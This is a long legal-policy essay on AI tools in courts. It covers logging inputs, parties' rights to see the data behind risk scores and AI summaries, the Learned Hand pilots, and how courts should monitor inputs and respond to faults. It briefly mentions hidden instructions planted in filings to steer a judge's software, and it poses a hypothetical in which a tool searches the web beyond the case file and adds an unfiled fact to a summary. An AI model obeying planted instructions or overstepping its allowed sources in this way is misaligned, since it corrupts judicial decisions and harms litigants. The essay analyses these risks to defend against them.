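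Fingerprints in a hash chain, with the latest hash held outside the court, would provide such a record, but only if the court fingerprints each document when it arrives. If the court waits until the AI tool reads an exhibit, an intruder could replace the exhibit before then, and the log would contain only the replacement's fingerprint. The court should therefore send each party a receipt with the fingerprint at filing. A plaintiff could then compare her own copy with the one the tool read, even if the intruder had also altered the court's log.

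## The parties' right to see and contest the inputs

A plaintiff can compare her copy of an exhibit with the one the AI tool read only if the court tells her which one that was. The argument for making courts do so has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A party may see and answer the material on which a court relies in deciding her case.
2. A court that relies on an AI system's output also relies on the input data behind it.
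3. So a party may see and answer the input data.

Few lawyers would reject the first premise outright, though it has limits. Most of the disagreement is about the second premise, especially when a judge reads a summary or draft and then checks it.

### A right to answer the material

Under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, each side must be able to see and comment on anything filed to influence the court's decision. European lawyers call this the adversarial principle. In *Nideröst-Huber v. Switzerland* (1997), a lower court had sent an appeal court comments that the parties never saw. The comments added nothing to the lower court's judgment and may not have affected the outcome. The European Court of Human Rights still found a violation, because the parties should decide for themselves whether a document needs a response.

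American courts derive a similar right from the Constitution's guarantee of due process. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gardner v. Florida* (1977). A jury convicted a man of murdering his wife and advised a life sentence. The judge sentenced him to death, relying partly on a presentence report, an investigator's account of a defendant's background. Neither side's lawyers had seen the report's confidential part. Three justices concluded that this denied the man due process, because he had "no opportunity to deny or explain" the information. Justice White reached the same result under the ban on cruel and unusual punishments.

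The man's lawyer had never asked for the full report, but the three justices did not hold that against his client. This matters even more with AI, because a lawyer who doesn't know that the court used a tool can't ask what data the tool received.

The right has exceptions. A judge may read statutes and precedents without telling anyone and may deliberate in private. Courts also sometimes withhold a document to protect a child or an informant. None of these exceptions clearly covers a defendant's own arrest record or a list of the files a tool received.

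### What two defendants could check

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His presentence report included scores from COMPAS, the commercial risk instrument, which rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation, and imposed sentences that included six years of confinement.

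In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of a score whose method was secret. The court accepted that defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information. A Wisconsin appeal court had already extended *Gardner* to lesser penalties in 1989, reasoning that nobody is better placed than the defendant to correct a report about him. But the justices held that Loomis had been able to check the information about him. He had the same COMPAS report as the judge, and it listed 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, such as how many times police had arrested him (12).

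COMPAS's method for weighting the answers and turning them into scores was secret, and the two sides could not agree on how it used Loomis's sex. An expert witness for Loomis testified that a sentencing court didn't know whether COMPAS was comparing him with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the scores, but not as the deciding factor, and required every report that included them to carry written warnings about this secrecy and other weaknesses.

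Loomis may not have seen all the inputs either. The 21 questions covered fixed facts about his record. According to the developer's guide, the scores also depend to a limited extent on things that can change, such as drug use and criminal associates. If an interviewer had recorded one of those wrongly, the list of questions would not have shown the error.

John Walls received much less. He pleaded no contest to a criminal threat in Kansas, and a court officer completed the LSI-R questionnaire, which rated him as high risk. Walls replied that he had no record of violence and no drug or alcohol problem. His lawyer asked to see the questionnaire but got the cover page, which showed only totals for broad topics. The trial judge ruled that the law on "diagnostic reports" covered only medical reports.

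In *State of Kansas v. John Keith Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals vacated Walls's sentence, holding that state law and due process each entitled him to see every question, every answer and the score for each. The ruling did not cover the company's proprietary material, which he hadn't requested. The opinion is unpublished, so it has limited weight as a precedent, but it is the clearest American ruling that a defendant may see the inputs to his own score. Scores for individual questions also reveal part of the method, so the ruling entitled him to slightly more than the inputs.

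Idaho has gone further by statute. Since 2019, when a court in a criminal case has considered a pretrial risk tool, the parties may review all the data and calculations behind the defendant's score. The records used to build and validate the tool must be open to the public, and nobody can invoke trade secrets to withhold them in a lawsuit. A defendant in Idaho with an outdated "pending charge" could see the entry, the points it added and the evidence for giving it that many points.

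### A phone contract and Article 86

The leading European decision, the EU Court of Justice's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), is about a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. An operator refused the contract to a woman known as CK because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The company gave her some information about the check, but that information suggested her credit was very good. According to the judgment, an expert appointed by the Austrian court said that to make sense of this, CK would need the personal data that went into the score, the value the company gave her for each factor, the formula, and the ranges within which different people got the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores it had calculated in the same way over a year, so that CK could check that the other information was true.

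The court did not require all of that, but the company had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied, so that CK could understand which of her data it had used and how. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that handing over an algorithm would not be enough, because an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation. Bird & Bird's *CJEU decision on algorithmic transparency and secret protection (CJEU C-203/22)*, a law firm's commentary, quotes a passage confirming that the company need not disclose the full algorithm.

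The judgment interprets the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR right to an explanation of a system's logic mainly covers decisions that software makes alone. It might not cover a decision by a judge who consults a score, although the same court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be the decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The right to a copy of one's personal data applies whether or not a decision is automated, so access to inputs is broader than access to the method. But national law can restrict both rights to protect court proceedings, and a separate directive governs data in criminal cases, so the judgment is more useful to courts as a model than as a binding rule.

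Article 86 of the AI Act applies more directly to courts but requires less. If a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, people who think the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't mention input data. A court could reply that the tool summarised the filings and that the judge then ruled for the employer because she found no evidence of bias against older workers. That explanation would be fair, but it wouldn't tell the plaintiff that the tool had lost a line of a deposition. Article 86 is also outside the chapter whose duties legislators postponed to December 2027, so lawyers can argue about whether it already applies.

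| Authority | Inputs | Method |
|---|---|---|
| *Gardner* | The defendant must be able to answer the information that the judge used | Not at issue |
| *Loomis* | The defendant saw 21 answers about his record | Weights and calculation stayed secret |
| *Walls* | Every question and answer | The score for each question, but no proprietary material |
| Dun & Bradstreet | Which personal data the company used | How it used them, but not the full algorithm |
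| Article 86 | Not mentioned | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Idaho | All data behind the defendant's own score | All calculations, and the records behind the tool |

The American cases and the Idaho statute concern risk scores or written reports, and CK's case concerned a credit score. None of them settles what a litigant may see when a language model has summarised her case.

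### When the judge checks the summary

The second premise is easy to defend for a risk score, because the score is calculated entirely from the inputs. In Walls's case, the law let the judge order the stricter kind of supervision only if the questionnaire put Walls at moderate risk or higher.

How much a judge relies on a summary or a draft depends on how she uses it. A judge who signs a draft without reading it relies on it completely, while one who reads the whole file and writes her ruling before opening the draft doesn't rely on it at all. Most judges who use these tools will fall somewhere between, for example by reading the summary first and then checking the passages it cites.

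Such a judge may be right to say that she relied on the passages, not the summary, for everything the summary mentions. But she still relied on the summary to decide where to look, and therefore for whatever she did not read herself. In the age discrimination case, four accurate quotations gave her no reason to look for the supervisor's admission on page 212. Her belief that the file held no stronger evidence came entirely from the tool.

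Shlomo Klapper founded the company behind the Learned Hand tool. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*, he recalls that some cases waited almost a year for him to find the five hours that long motions required. If a tool cuts that reading to one hour, the judge depends on the tool for much of what he or she would have read in the other four.

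Courts have usually determined whether a judge relied on undisclosed information by asking the judge. After *Gardner*, the Florida Supreme Court ordered trial judges in some death penalty cases to state whether they had considered information unknown to the defendant. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Alford v. Florida* (1978), one judge replied that he had not. The judge in the Florida Supreme Court's *Funchess v. State* (1979) gave the same answer at first. When the court asked him to clarify, he said he had had a confidential part of the presentence report before him.

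The judge who sentenced Loomis told him in court that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. The judge later said that the sentence would have been exactly the same without the score, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that he had given it "little or no weight". He may well have been right, since Loomis had a long record, but he could also have been honestly mistaken, because people are often poor judges of what influenced them. Neither Loomis nor an appeal court could test the claim.

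In a separate opinion in that case, Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that judges may consider a score along with other factors but may not rely on it. If defendants had a right to see the inputs only when a judge relied on the score in this sense, they could almost never use that right, because the judge would have to admit breaking the rule. *Gardner* required less, since the death sentence there rested only "in part" on the secret information. Idaho's statute avoids the problem by requiring only that the court "considered" the tool.

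A court could adapt Idaho's approach for language models by treating an output as relied on if it dealt with the facts or merits of the case and reached the judge before she decided. This test would cover summaries and draft rulings but not spelling checks. Sometimes the parties would receive an input list for a summary that the judge read and ignored. That seems a minor drawback compared with having to ask her what she was thinking, and an input log can show whether the output reached her before she decided.

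Disclosing the inputs would give the parties new information even if they wrote most of those inputs themselves. They have the documents, but they don't know which ones reached the tool, in which version, or how much of the text was lost in conversion, and they can't work this out from a summary.

### Material that nobody filed

American and European judges must not discuss the merits of a case with one side without the other's knowledge. A hidden instruction in a filing is an attempt to communicate with the judge's software in the same way. The American Bar Association's model code of judicial conduct, which most states have adopted in some form, also forbids judges to investigate the facts of a case on their own, including online.

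Suppose the tool in the age discrimination case can search the web. While summarising the filings, it finds an old newspaper interview in which the plaintiff says she is thinking of retiring, and adds a sentence about it to the summary. Neither party filed the interview. If the judge had found it herself, she would have broken the rule against private investigation, and the effect on the plaintiff is much the same when software does the searching. In a similar case, *Krčmář and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2000), the Czech Constitutional Court had gathered documents on its own initiative and used them without showing them to the applicants. The European Court of Human Rights found that this breached the adversarial principle.

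The simplest protection is to limit the tool's search to the case file and a database of legal sources. If the tool searches further, the court should send the parties whatever it finds about the facts and invite comment before ruling. Even a search of the court's own records of past cases might turn up another lawsuit by the same plaintiff, which the judge could otherwise use only if somebody had raised it or she had notified the parties.

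The parties need less protection when the input is a legal source, because judges have always been free to find law that nobody cited, and their rulings name the authorities they rely on. In Europe, a court may have to invite comment before it decides a case on a legal ground that neither side expected. The same should apply when an AI tool suggests the ground.

A prompt is harder to classify. The judge writes it, so it is not a secret message from a party, but it can give the model facts or draw facts out of it. If the judge types "the plaintiff had two written warnings" when the file contains only one, her mistake becomes an input and may carry over into the draft. If she asks how long it usually takes a manager of 58 to find a new job, the model may generate an answer from its training data. That answer is evidence from outside the file, and a list of documents would not reveal it.

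A court can forbid judges to ask the model for facts about the dispute that are not in the file, just as they may not phone an expert privately. If a judge receives such a fact, she should disregard it or put it to the parties. The court doesn't have to publish prompts, and her requests for arguments, criticism and clearer wording can stay private.

### The law clerk comparison

The strongest support for letting judges keep their preparatory work private comes from the UK Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which covers judges in England and Wales. Judges are "not generally obliged" to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment, and the same applies to their use of AI if they follow the guidance's other advice. The guidance lists summarising as a potentially useful task and advises against using AI for legal analysis. Requiring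 judges to list every article, conversation and note that helped them would lengthen judgments without making them fairer.

But the guidance attaches a condition: "Judges must always read the underlying documents." If they do, a line missing from a summary does little harm, and the argument for disclosure is weak. However, a judge who reads everything saves much less time, and saving time is a main reason for using the tool. The parties also cannot check whether the judge has read the documents.

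The most common comparison is to a law clerk's memo. Courts don't show the parties what a clerk wrote to the judge, even if the judge copies whole paragraphs of it into her ruling. Rob Oftring Jr., a court spokesman quoted in the Los Angeles Times, makes this comparison for Learned Hand. He says research attorneys and clerks have long helped judges with summaries, research and drafting without taking over the judges' role in deciding.

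The comparison between a language model and a clerk is good, but it justifies less secrecy than courts claim. A clerk's drafts are confidential, but the parties know what the clerk read because they each have a copy of the case file. The model code of judicial conduct lets judges consult their staff but tells them to avoid receiving facts from outside the record that way. If courts treated a language model exactly like a clerk, its drafts would stay private, and the parties would be entitled to assume that it had received the whole file and no other evidence. They can't safely assume that today, but a list of the model's inputs would let them check.

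### Learned Hand in California and Michigan

The AI tool Learned Hand summarises motions and drafts orders using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026) describes pilots in two of California's largest courts. Los Angeles County has a contract worth about $314,000 and began testing the tool in February 2026. In Riverside County, attorneys who work for the court use it mainly to draft research memos for judges in civil and probate cases.

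CalMatters asked both courts whether plaintiffs knew about the tests, and both refused to say. Their policies require disclosure only if generative AI wrote an entire document. The Los Angeles court also requires judges to review and edit the tool's drafts before adopting them, so a judge who follows that rule might never have to disclose anything. David Slayton, the court's chief executive, told the Los Angeles Times that state rules require judges to consider disclosing their use of generative AI, but not to disclose it.

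Accounts of the Los Angeles pilot don't quite agree. The Los Angeles Times reports that half a dozen civil judges have the software and can use it to draft tentative rulings, the provisional decisions a court issues before a hearing. A court spokesperson told CalMatters that the tests use motions judges have already decided, and that the court is months, if not years, away from putting such a tool into use. If the spokesperson is right, nobody in a pending case has lost a chance to object. But the contract allows tests on live cases and, later, use of the tool for some criminal motions, including requests to suppress evidence.

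Michigan's Supreme Court began using Learned Hand in the summer of 2025 to review applications for permission to appeal, in both criminal and civil cases. It is unclear whether the court tells applicants that it uses the tool. The court usually turns down such applications in a sentence or two, so a prisoner whose application failed could not tell from the order whether a summary had left out his best argument.

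Klapper's main reply is that users can check the tool's work. A feature called Deep Verify checks each sentence of a draft against its sources, and links let the judge open those sources. He also argues that a machine is easier to test for bias than a judge is. Both points have some merit, but the links are for the judge, not the parties, and they don't show what the tool missed. The company says it tests for bias and accuracy but has not yet published any results.

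Some critics worry that the tool will influence judges as well as make mistakes. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, told CalMatters that he did not want to risk a mistake by the tool, particularly in a criminal case. He and a judge who spoke anonymously also told the Los Angeles Times that a draft can settle a judge's view before she has formed her own. Hochman says a clerk's draft can do this too. If they are right, a judge relies on a draft even when she edits it heavily, which strengthens the second premise.

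The Open Government Partnership's *Justice and Artificial Intelligence* recommends that courts disclose when and how they use AI, including when its role is only advisory. A standard sentence in each ruling would be enough to start with. It would tell the parties that there were inputs they could ask to see, although it would not reveal the inputs themselves.

### Trade secrets and delay

Trade secrets are a weak reason to withhold inputs. A company may own a formula, but it doesn't own facts such as a man's arrest on 3 March. None of the companies or courts above used trade secrets to justify withholding a person's own answers, with the partial exception of Dun & Bradstreet, which argued that it had already told CK enough.

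Trade secrets are a better reason to withhold the method than the inputs, but without the method a person may be unable to show that a wrong input mattered, as Glenn Rodríguez found with his COMPAS form. The CJEU suggested telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. If the company still fears exposing its trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the competing interests. National law cannot give trade secrets automatic priority.

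This remedy quickly reveals a short formula if the court reports exact scores. The man in the bail case has a score of 4. If the court tells him what his score would be after changing each of the four answers in turn, he gets 1, 6, 6 and 3, and anyone can work out that the answers are worth 3, 2, 2 and 1 points. If the court reports only whether he would still count as high risk, he learns that removing either the pending charge or the earlier conviction would put him below the high-risk threshold. That is what he needs to know, and the formula stays mostly hidden. But Idaho's answer seems better for a points formula that decides who goes to jail, because such a formula contains little worth protecting.

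Delay is a more serious concern, particularly in a bail hearing that lasts only minutes. The justices in *Gardner* answered a similar worry by noting that a judge can disregard a disputed item, or take the time to settle it if it is important. In the bail case, the judge could recalculate the score without the disputed charge. But if a bare denial were enough, every defendant would deny his pending charges. The lawyer should have to give a reason, such as the date the prosecutor dropped the case, which a phone call can usually confirm.

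With language models, most of the delay would come from appeals. In a 600-page file, at least one page will nearly always have converted badly to text, and the losing side could appeal over it. Courts can prevent this by requiring the party to show that the missing text bears on a disputed issue. Under that rule, a party could appeal over the supervisor's remark but not over a smudged cover letter.

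### One disclosure in each case

Here is what a fair disclosure might contain in the two invented cases.

| | The defendant's bail score | The plaintiff's draft ruling |
|---|---|---|
| What the party receives | Each answer, its source and last update, the points it added, and the effect of changing it | A notice that the court used AI, the files and versions it read, the text extracted from them, the passages it retrieved, and anything from outside the file |
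| What the party can contest | Whether the record is his, whether it is current, and whether the answer follows the instrument's manual | Missing or outdated documents, lost text, and facts that nobody filed |
| What stays closed | Other people's records, and the judge's notes | The judge's prompts and discarded drafts, and the provider's code |

The defendant's lawyer and the prosecutor get the same one page before the hearing. The lawyer sees that nobody has updated the shoplifting record since March, and the prosecutor's office confirms by email that it dropped the charge. The court officer corrects the entry, and the score falls from 4 to 1. The lawyer can then argue about his client's actual situation rather than a score that counts a dropped charge. If the charge really were pending, he could still argue that an unproven shoplifting charge is weak evidence of whether his client will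 come back to court. That would challenge the method, and he could do it properly only if he knew how many points the charge had added.

Suppose the court issues a tentative ruling for the employer and sends both sides the input list with it. California courts often post such rulings only the afternoon before the hearing, which is too late to check 600 pages. But the plaintiff's lawyer only needs to check the five remarks her case depends on. She searches the extracted text for each and finds only four. She tells the judge that the text of page 212 is missing a line, which contains an admission, and quotes it. The judge opens the original page and reads the line there.

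The lawyer can ask the judge to consider the remark before making the ruling final, but cannot require the judge to run the tool again or produce a new draft. The employer's lawyer can answer that the supervisor was talking about a different vacancy, and the judge then has to decide which lawyer is right.

The plaintiff may still suspect that the judge asked the AI system only for the weaknesses in her case, and she cannot find out unless a higher court unseals the record. The justices in *Gardner* thought that an appeal court must be able to see the full presentence report even if a judge had good reason to keep part of it from the defence. Although that was a death penalty case, the same arrangement would suit prompts. Three appeal judges could read the prompts, though the plaintiff still could not see them herself, as she wants to.

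## Who monitors the inputs and what happens after an alarm

Someone has to check for errors across cases and be able to act on them. A lawyer who finds a line missing from page 212 of a deposition can correct it in her own client's case, but she has no reason to ask whether the same software dropped lines from 300 other depositions, and no way to find out.

| Monitor | What it can see | Incentives | Powers |
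|---|---|---|---|
| Judge in the case | One file at a time, and the originals if she opens them | Wants a correct ruling but is short of time | Can disregard an output or correct an input in that case |
| Court administration | The input log, the case database and fault reports for every case | Wants cases to keep moving and dislikes embarrassment | Can repair, suspend or replace the system |
| Provider | Its own software in many courts, and any logs the contract opens to it | Wants satisfied customers, but publicity about a fault costs sales | Can fix the software, but not a police record or a ruling |
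| Independent auditor | Whatever the law or the contract opens, usually a sample | Depends on who chooses and pays the auditor | Can report, and sometimes publish |
| Outside regulator | Documents and logs that it requests | Has no stake in the court's workload, but has many other systems to watch | Can act against the product, but not change a ruling |

Administrators are well placed to run routine checks because they hold the log and can repair the system. They also have the strongest motive to conceal a fault, as when managers in England decided not to tell judges about missing documents. A provider may notice a fault first if three courts complain in the same week, but it can't open the police file to learn which value is right. A sensible arrangement is for administrators to run the weekly checks and an auditor they neither choose nor pay to repeat some of them.

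### The judge as the safeguard

Many courts would say that the judge is already their monitor. Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, issued the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) on 9 October, promising that AI will support judges' decisions and not replace them. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) reports that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. CEPEJ has had no reports of any court letting software decide cases without human supervision, so the same safeguard exists, at least on paper, everywhere its catalogue covers.

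The usual worry is automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's recommendations and stop looking for anything it hasn't flagged. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, volunteers flew a simulated aircraft, some with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. Those with the aid missed events it failed to flag and followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

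Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, however, found no sign in studies of risk scores that judges rely too heavily on the scores. In a laboratory study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people who saw an algorithm's advice changed their predictions in only 7% of cases. In another, by Green and Chen, people given an algorithm's advice predicted better than people without it but worse than the algorithm alone, so following the advice more often would have improved their predictions.

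The field evidence is also modest. Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 observational studies and found that courts jailed fewer people after adopting risk tools, with an odds ratio of 0.63. For a court that had jailed 40% of defendants, that would mean a drop to about 30%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the researchers rated the evidence as weak. The randomised trial described earlier, in which judges followed 70% of the recommendations, found no effect on accuracy. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that a sentencing score's influence declined over time.

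Judges who depart from a score don't always improve on it. In Virginia, a defendant's race predicted whether judges would depart from the score, and these departures lengthened the sentences of Black defendants. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges in bail cases and found a minority who outperformed the algorithm, apparently by making good use of facts it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges were much more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although these addresses predict little.

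This is decent evidence that judges don't follow recommendations blindly, but none of it tests whether they notice wrong inputs. A judge may override a score because the defendant seems remorseful or the charge is minor, and neither reason is related to a stale entry. If overrides are unrelated to input errors, a judge who follows 70% of all recommendations also follows about 70% of those that rest on a false entry. The findings also may not apply to language models. A judge can compare a score with her own impression of the defendant, but a summary often replaces the reading that would have given her one. The aircraft experiment is closer to that situation, since the danger there was also an event that the machine did not report.

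A single judge, however sceptical, hears too few cases to notice drift in the data quickly. Suppose a software update makes some dismissed charges look as if they were still pending, and the share of defendants with a pending charge rises from 25% to 35%. A judge who hears 20 bail cases a month would see about seven such defendants instead of five, but she would see seven or more in about one month out of five even without the fault. If she kept a careful tally, she would need about 156 cases, or nearly eight months, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Ten judges together hear 200 cases a month, so someone who pooled their cases would find about 70 defendants with a pending charge instead of 50. An increase that large would occur by chance only about once in 900 months.

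Differences in error rates between groups are even harder for the judge to detect. The bias audit described earlier needed about 375 checked cases from each group. If five of the judge's 20 defendants a month belong to the smaller group, she would need more than six years to reach that number, and she would have to compare every entry with its source.

The judge hears things that no statistical test can detect, such as a defendant's objection that the prosecutor dropped the charge. Her corrections are useful to the whole court if somebody collects them. If ten judges each fix one false "pending charge" in a month, each may think the mistake is isolated. A box on the screen where judges enter their reasons for changing an entry would let the court see all ten corrections together.

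### Inspecting a court without influencing it

Anyone who monitors a court's inputs learns a lot about its judges. A ministry with access to the log could see which judge overrides the score most often, or how many drafts she discarded, and use that to decide promotions. Judges therefore have a serious reason to keep the government out of the monitoring.

Refusing all inspection does not make a court independent, because it still depends on its provider. The Justice Gap's *Senior judge warns of dangers of ‘gradual drift’ towards AI justice* covers a lecture in which Dame Victoria Sharp, a senior English judge, argued that judges need freedom from hidden dependencies as well as from direct pressure. She fears a court that looks independent while relying on technology that "we cannot inspect, challenge or control".

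European law only partly settles who should monitor the inputs to a court's AI system. Article 55(3) of the GDPR bars data protection authorities from supervising courts "acting in their judicial capacity". The EU Court of Justice read those words broadly in *X and Z v Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2022), applying them to a Dutch court that had let journalists see case documents. They almost certainly also cover the data an AI system receives in a pending case. The GDPR's recitals suggest that countries entrust this supervision to special bodies within the judiciary. In Ireland, the Chief Justice assigns a judge to do it.

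Article 74(8) of the AI Act covers market surveillance, the public supervision of products, for high-risk systems in the administration of justice, among others. Each country must assign this task to its data protection authority or to another body that meets the same conditions of independence. The surveillance must not affect judicial independence or interfere with courts' judicial activities. A data protection authority, which must stay out of a court's judicial work under the GDPR, could therefore be responsible for supervising the court's software under the AI Act.

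The two rules are compatible if the authority examines the product and a judicial body examines its use in cases. The authority could then read the provider's documentation, run tests and ask for the logs that the provider holds. But an input fault can involve both the product and its use. If the authority discovers that a tenth of defendants have a wrong "pending charge" entry, it can presumably act against a provider that caused the fault. It is much less clear whether the authority can tell a court to stop using the score at upcoming bail hearings.

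An inspector can avoid most of the danger to judges' independence by working on closed cases, with codes in place of judges' names, and by reading inputs and outputs but not prompts. She should report on the system and never on whether a ruling was right. If a fault occurs while the system is in use, she can't wait for the cases to close and has to look at coded fields in pending ones. She should then give every judge the same warning at the same time, so that nobody can suspect her of speaking privately to one judge about a defendant.

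Several proposals would put the inspector inside the judiciary. *Justice in the time of algorithms*, an opinion article in the Deccan Herald, calls for AI committees in India's High Courts and Supreme Court. Judges would sit on them with technologists, data protection experts and ethicists, and oversee each tool from the first idea through to monitoring its performance. Some Australian courts already have more modest committees. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Governance to support AI innovation* describes a technology committee at the state's County Court that reviewed a speech-to-text pilot, and an informal group of lawyers and coroners at the Coroners Court. Such bodies protect judges from the government well, but they protect parties less well from the courts' own mistakes, because a committee that finds a fault in a tool it approved has to admit its own misjudgment. It would be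 better for one group to approve tools and another to check them.

### Rules on paper and oversight in practice

The European Union's duties are detailed but mostly untried. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a court that uses a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the court has reason to think that using the system as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. Public authorities also may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database.

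Article 27 also requires a public body to carry out an assessment before it first uses a system. The body must identify the people the system may harm, arrange human oversight and decide what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. Courts may supply some of this data. Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident to the authority, normally within 15 days of learning of it. A breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights counts as a serious incident.

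For input data, the weak point is that monitoring follows the provider's instructions. If the instructions for a bail score require only a check that the service is running, a court could follow them and never compare an entry with its source. Any obligation to make that comparison would have to come from the court's separate duty over the input data it controls. Articles 26 and 27 do not apply until December 2027, so nobody can yet say how courts will behave. Articles 72 and 73 are outside the postponed chapter, as is the right to an explanation in Article 86, so lawyers can dispute the starting date of all three.

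In Brazil, Resolution 615/2025 of the National Council of Justice (CNJ, 2025) already governs the development, audit, monitoring and use of AI in the courts. Tamer (2025), in *Regulação da inteligência artificial no Judiciário brasileiro*, notes that the resolution replaced one from 2020 and does not bind the Supreme Federal Court. Courts must enter their systems in Sinapses, the national register, and high-risk systems need regular audits and continuous monitoring.

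A national committee oversees this. Its 15 members include representatives of the bar, the prosecutors and the public defenders, according to Itabira Online. It can revise a system's risk classification, and it can examine commercial tools on its own initiative or on request. The seats for lawyers matter because public defenders hear about wrong inputs from their clients and gain nothing by keeping quiet. The council also includes judges, prosecutors, lawyers and members of civil society, which *Resolução n. 615/2025 do Conselho Nacional de Justiça sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2026) treats as a strength. However, the council's president appoints all the committee's members under an amendment that the CNJ (2026) approved in March.

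Practice was well behind the text at the end of 2025. CNJ's *Ata n. 2395889* (2025), the minutes of a committee meeting on 7 November, records that two days earlier the committee had sent state, federal and labour courts a circular asking what AI projects they had, with ten days to reply. The circular covered initiatives as well as finished systems, so it doesn't prove that Sinapses was incomplete, but the committee would have had much less to ask if it had had a reliable register. In June 2026 the council's technical note on hidden instructions still proposed using Sinapses to list every system.

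England and Wales have fewer binding rules and a more centralised arrangement. A steering group chaired by Birss must assess the legal, ethical, security and data protection issues before any new product or use goes ahead, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. The position statement, quoted by Legal Cheek, describes the group as the "sole route for oversight" of AI tools and the place to take concerns. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, reports that judges may use only approved tools with web access disabled. Disabling web access closes one way for facts that nobody filed to get into a summary. Pilots tested how much human checking the tools need, but none of these accounts gives the results.

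HM Courts & Tribunals Service (HMCTS) runs the databases, not the judges' group, and it set up its own steering group in June 2025 (HMCTS, *Strategic Engagement Group meeting*, 2025). In *Using artificial intelligence to improve justice services* (2026), HMCTS says it tests, reviews and monitors every AI tool before and after introduction, and promises that people can contest a tool's outputs. When a member of the House of Lords asked about safeguards, a justice minister replied that the independent judiciary has its own procedures and policies (Parallel Parliament, *Courts*, 2025). If a database fault hid a medical report from an approved summarising tool, each group could reasonably think the other was responsible for noticing.

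Outsiders can't easily check the claim about monitoring either. Natalie Byrom, a former technology adviser to HMCTS, writes in a report for the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory that family judges' uses of Microsoft Copilot have emerged piecemeal through guidance and speeches instead of a published process (summarised in Hilborne 2026, *Family law AI tools “could make conflict worse”*).

California regulates the people who use AI in its courts more than the AI systems themselves. Rule 10.430, which the state's Judicial Council adopted in July 2025, requires any court that allows generative AI to have a policy. The policy must forbid staff from entering confidential information into public systems and require reasonable steps to verify what the AI produces. The rule applies to judges only outside their adjudicative work, which an advisory standard covers instead. Courts could therefore run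 the Learned Hand pilots and comply without anyone monitoring the inputs. Risk scores fall outside the rule because they are not generative. A separate state law requires pretrial agencies to revalidate risk-scoring tools at least every three years, but a fault lasting six months can begin and end between two validations.

CEPEJ published guidelines on generative AI for courts in December 2025. Prince, in *AI and the evolving risks to justice*, describes them as a framework for using AI in the administration of justice. The guidelines aren't binding, and CEPEJ can't inspect courts. CEPEJ's June 2026 report also found that developers of judicial AI often pursue technology for its own sake rather than to solve a clearly defined problem. This makes monitoring harder, because a court that never decided what a tool was for will struggle to decide which inputs the tool needs.

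### A coding fault in 1,200 cases

Whatever the rules require, each court has to decide what its staff will do when an alarm goes off. The procedure below deals with an invented fault in the hypothetical bail formula, where a pending charge adds 3 points and a total of 4 means high risk.

On 1 March, the court's case-management software starts storing some dismissed charges under a new code. The court's own program for filling in the score's input fields doesn't recognise the code, and it treats any charge with an unknown outcome as pending. By the end of August, the court has scored 1,200 people.

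1. Alert. In early September, a defence lawyer reads his client's inputs and objects that a "pending" charge ended months ago. A clerk could correct the entry in two minutes and forget about it, which is how such faults survive. The court needs a single place for complaints, failed checks and warnings from providers, and a rule that whoever corrects an entry also reports it.
2. Triage. The same day, an officer opens the documents behind 20 recent entries of "pending charge: yes" and finds six of them wrong. An isolated slip would have given none or one. Since these entries can put people in jail, the fault goes to the top of the list. A misspelt street name could wait a week.
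3. Preservation. Before anybody repairs anything, the court copies the log, the program and its table of codes, and stops all scheduled deletion. If it keeps logs for only six months, the minimum in the AI Act, it is already losing the entries from early March. Where a provider is investigating a serious incident, Article 73 forbids it to alter the system in ways that could obscure the cause before it has informed the authorities.
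4. Suspension or manual fallback. The fault affects one field, so officers can check that field by hand. About 70 entries a month at five minutes each take six hours. If several fields were wrong, the court should stop using the score. The randomised trial suggests that judges would decide about as accurately without it.
5. Notice to judges and parties. Every judge with bail cases gets a short message that day: since 1 March, "pending charge: yes" may be false, so ask the prosecutor. Prosecutors and defence lawyers get the same message. The court doesn't wait until it knows the full extent of the fault.
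6. Search. In the log, 420 of the 1,200 people have a pending charge. For 150 of them, the entry rests on a charge with the new code. Thirty of those 150 have another charge that really is pending, so their answer was right anyway. The other 120 have a wrong answer.
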